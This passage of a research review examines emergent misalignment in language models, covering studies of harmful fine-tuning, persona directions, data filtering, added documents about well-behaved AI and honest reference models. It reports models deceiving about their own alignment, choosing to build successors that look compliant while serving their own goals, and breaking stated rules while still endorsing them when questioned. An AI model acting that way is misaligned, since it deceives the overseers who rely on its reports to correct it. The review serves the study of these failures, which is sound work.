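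Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing character to the assistant's role rather than teach a new one. They can't yet tell whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written style caused this effect. Training by reward involves both, because it reinforces answers the model wrote as the assistant. A fictional villain in the anchor text may therefore do little harm until training rewards the assistant for behaving like him.

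Nadaf tested the link more directly in Qwen2.5-14B. He recorded the model's internal activity as it read identical answers, once after a description of a reckless speaker and once after a description of a careful one. He used the difference to find a small set of directions in that activity. Adding these directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Removing them throughout harmful fine-tuning lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing.

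However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the experiment didn't separate learning that behaviour from generalising it. Nadaf also took the directions from a model that had already learned to be an assistant, so the experiment doesn't show that they came from human text. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide a little of the missing evidence. They found that a pretrained model's internal activity on a question, before any harmful training, helped predict how misaligned the answer would be after that training.

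### Evidence against the account

Some fine-tuned models don't behave as consistently as a single malicious character should. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained copies of a 32-billion-weight model on six kinds of bad answers. They asked each copy whether it was more like an AI described as aligned or one described as misaligned. Copies trained on risky financial advice, dangerous sports advice or bad medical advice chose the misaligned one in 96–100% of runs.

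Copies trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned AI every time. Yet when they answered each test question ten times, the insecure-code copy gave at least one harmful answer to 65% of the questions, the security-advice copy to 97% and the legal-advice copy to 92%. When the insecure-code copy had to pick its own answer from a pair, it recognised 97% of its harmless answers but 14% of its harmful ones.

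A harmful model that claims to be honest could still fit the account, since a deceiver would claim the same. But if the account fits harmful models whether they admit or deny what they are, neither result tests it. Weckauff and colleagues think training may strengthen the traits behind harmful behaviour without much affecting those behind self-description. Their early analysis of the models' internal activity supports this, since it found the two represented almost independently.

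Two other papers explain emergent misalignment differently. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning can weaken a model's ability to tell characters apart. When models trained this way answered questionnaires in various roles, they chose extreme ratings more often and were less consistent when they repeated the same role. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the effect to the erosion of safety training. That can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found the effect equally strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

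Models also recover faster than the simple example predicts. With its invented numbers, it would take more than 34,000 honest answers to offset 6,000 lies. Wang and colleagues needed only 120 examples of secure code to bring a model trained on 6,000 insecure ones down to 0.1% misalignment. So training doesn't add up evidence the way Bayes' rule would. Some quick recoveries may also have a more mundane cause. In the experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples seemed to realign a model permanently, but this was largely because the two sets of answers differed in length. When the lengths were evened out, the researchers could make the model misaligned again repeatedly.

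Even the security-course result doesn't always hold. In Nadaf's fine-tuning runs, models trained on the insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, and models trained on the same code presented as teaching material did so 4.5–8.0% of the time. The first training step did show the expected difference, pushing the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers when the code was not presented as teaching material. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that scores also shift substantially when a different judge rates the same answers, and describes the cause of the broad effect as still contested. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many studies of deception, sycophancy and emergent misalignment need stronger evidence before anyone uses them to make decisions about releasing models.

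A fault also doesn't always spread. In the therapy experiment with simulated users, the model encouraged harm among the few users who rewarded it and treated the others properly. Marks and colleagues discuss a possible mechanism for such cases, in which a model rewarded for holding users' attention learns a simple rule for choosing whichever character appeals to each user. The system as a whole would then pursue attention even though none of its characters had that goal, and studying the assistant's character would not reveal this.

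They also report a result that the assistant's character doesn't obviously explain. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose between a task the model preferred and a harmful one. The model had to write the user's next word. It wrote the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, the pretrained model behind it usually gave the two results about equal probability. Later training had evidently changed how the model predicts the user's words as well as the assistant's.

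The best supported claim is that models have internal features, apparently formed in pretraining, that correspond to bad characters in text, and that narrow training can strengthen these features. It is much less certain that a model settles on one coherent character, or that a single lie would have anything like the effect in the example.

### Labelling or removing text

If the anchor's characters come from its text, developers might improve the anchor by changing that text. One way is to keep all the text but label it. Korbak and colleagues (2023) brought human preferences into pretraining. In one version, conditional training, a program scores each passage and puts a good or bad label in front of it. The model learns to predict both kinds of passage, and developers later supply the good label whenever they want an answer.

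The benefit depends on how well the scoring program recognises lies. By Bayes' rule,

P(lie | good label) = P(good label | lie) · P(lie) / P(good label)

Suppose the program marks 90% of lies and 5% of honest statements as bad. If 1% of all statements are lies, only 0.1% of the statements labeled good are lies. With a reward advantage of 1 point for lying and β at 0.2, the best policy's rate of lying falls from 60% to about 14%. But the lies still labeled good are the ones the program missed, and if the later reward comes from a similar program, those same lies will be rewarded.

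A second way is to remove the unwanted text. Tice and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they used a list of terms to remove most discussion of AI, including stories about evil machines. This removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, which they replaced with more of the remaining text.

Each test question described a situation and offered the model two actions. In one question, the model has to design its own successor. It can make the successor follow the developers' specification, or make one that is loyal to the model's own goals but looks compliant to evaluators. Before any training as an assistant, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time on the main set of questions, and the filtered model chose it 31% of the time.

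The filter removed text about AI, not people's lies, so the result doesn't show what a filter for deceit would achieve. Such a filter would also be much harder to build, since a list of terms can't pick out lies.

### Adding text about well-behaved AI

Models seem to take ideas about how an AI behaves from what people have written about AI. Marks and colleagues wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, with words about hiding a secret goal, and the model filled in the goal as making paperclips. This is a stock example in writing about AI takeovers, and they think it extremely implausible that Claude's later training encouraged this response. They recommend adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training text as better role models.

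Tice and colleagues tried this too. For each question in their main set, they had other models write thousands of documents, including news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction, about AIs in similar situations. They added documents in which the AI behaves well to one model's training text, and documents in which it behaves badly to another's. The additions made up about 1% of the text in each case. They generated no documents for a second set of questions, which tested whether the effect carried over to new situations.

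| Training text | Misaligned choices, main questions | Misaligned choices, questions without documents |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, even on questions that no documents covered. Adding documents only in the last tenth of pretraining still gave much of the benefit, so a developer could improve an existing model without starting again. After both models were trained further as assistants and instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples still chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The additions lowered average scores on general tests of ability by 2–4 percentage points.

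The test only asks a model to choose between two described actions, so it measures what the model predicts an AI would do more than how the model itself would act in a long task with a reward at stake. The added text also didn't protect the models against emergent misalignment, since narrow harmful training could still change the better character they started with.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) measured how little of this training is needed. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following the rules of a charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a model of about 110 billion weights on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter. Then they fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later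 conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

The researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2%, replaced by ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. When asked about the charter in conversation, it still stated the rules correctly and endorsed them about as often as before, so these questions would not have revealed the change.

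Bayes' rule helps explain why so few examples mattered. A clerk who follows the charter and one who wants the lowest price give the same answer in the other 8,028 examples, so those examples are no evidence about which clerk the model is playing. If each of the 164 conflicting examples multiplied the odds by 1.1, their combined effect would be to multiply the odds by about six million. The same could happen with honesty. An honest speaker and a clever deceiver would both give most of an assistant's training answers, so the only evidence to distinguish them would be the few answers in which a lie earned more reward.

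Training by reward weakened the effect of the documents even without conflicting examples. Charter documents made a smaller model follow the charter 34 percentage points more often after fine-tuning on examples, but only 8 points more often after training by reward without written reasoning. When the model could reason first, it sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the cheapest crew.

The large developers' results conflict. Baines and colleagues cite Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), who found that documents about the company's written principles for Claude improved behaviour in new tasks, and that the improvement could survive training by reward. They also cite Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), who found that such effects tended to disappear during training on reasoning. Baines and colleagues used public methods and expect that the companies have better ones. In their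 own experiments, added text worked best when later training showed the desired behaviour in full, which is when developers need the text least.

### Choosing an honest reference

Developers can also change the reference model without changing the pretraining text, for example by training that model on answers selected for honesty before reinforcement learning begins. Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that a stronger penalty for diverging from an honest reference model reduced learned deception.

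In the example with deceivers, an honest reference gives the deceiver a lower probability at the start. Suppose supervised training reduces it from 1 in 50 to 1 in 5,000. One lie then raises it to only 1%, instead of about 50%, but a second lie raises it to 33% and a third to 96%. The honest reference gives developers more time to notice the first lies and stop rewarding them, but it doesn't help for long if training keeps rewarding lies.

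The KL penalty for playing the deceiver throughout a conversation rises from 3.9 to 8.5 nats. That is still well below the 20 nats that a β of 0.05 allows when rewards run from 0 to 1, so an honest reference also needs a reasonably strong penalty.

Honesty on average isn't enough either, because the rate of lying varies with context. Developers would have to measure the reference's rate of lying in situations where lying benefits the speaker, such as sales conversations. They would also need example answers from people who stay honest in those situations. The imitator that asks for help would need these answers too.

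Developers normally compute the penalty only on the prompts they use for training. If those prompts are all sales conversations, the penalty does not increase when the model also starts giving worse medical advice. Including medical prompts in the calculation would penalize this change too, but would require more computing.

According to *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), a KL penalty towards the original model suppresses emergent misalignment, but a small amount of further training without the penalty lets it spread again. The penalty also made it much harder for the model to learn harmless tasks that differed from its earlier behaviour. Even an honest reference can therefore prevent a model from learning skills that the reference lacks.

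### What a model might lose without deceit

A model trained on text without deceit may be worse at recognising it, and so a poor adviser to someone who has received a fraudulent letter and a poor judge of other models' answers. If the character account is right, the model may also have trouble keeping to an honest character, because it would need to distinguish honest speakers from dishonest ones.

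The nearest evidence concerns toxic language. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) trained a series of models on text with increasing amounts of toxic material. Models trained on more of it classified toxic text better and represented toxicity more separately from other concepts. They also wrote more toxic text at first, but standard methods then removed this habit more easily than in models that had seen less toxic material. The results suggest that this advantage can shrink if too much of the training text is toxic.

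Tice and colleagues found something similar. Before later training, the model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI made more misaligned choices on the main questions than the unfiltered model, but after that training it made fewer. Many of their documents about good behaviour also describe an AI that considers a harmful action and then rejects it, so the most successful model was also trained on text about misconduct.

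Toxic language is easier to learn about than deceit because insults are visible in the text. Novels and fraud warnings explain the lies that scams and fake reviews conceal, so removing the novels and warnings would probably weaken a model's ability to recognise deceit more than removing the scams would. Conditional training avoids this choice by keeping all the text and labelling it, but the labels are only as reliable as the program that assigns them.
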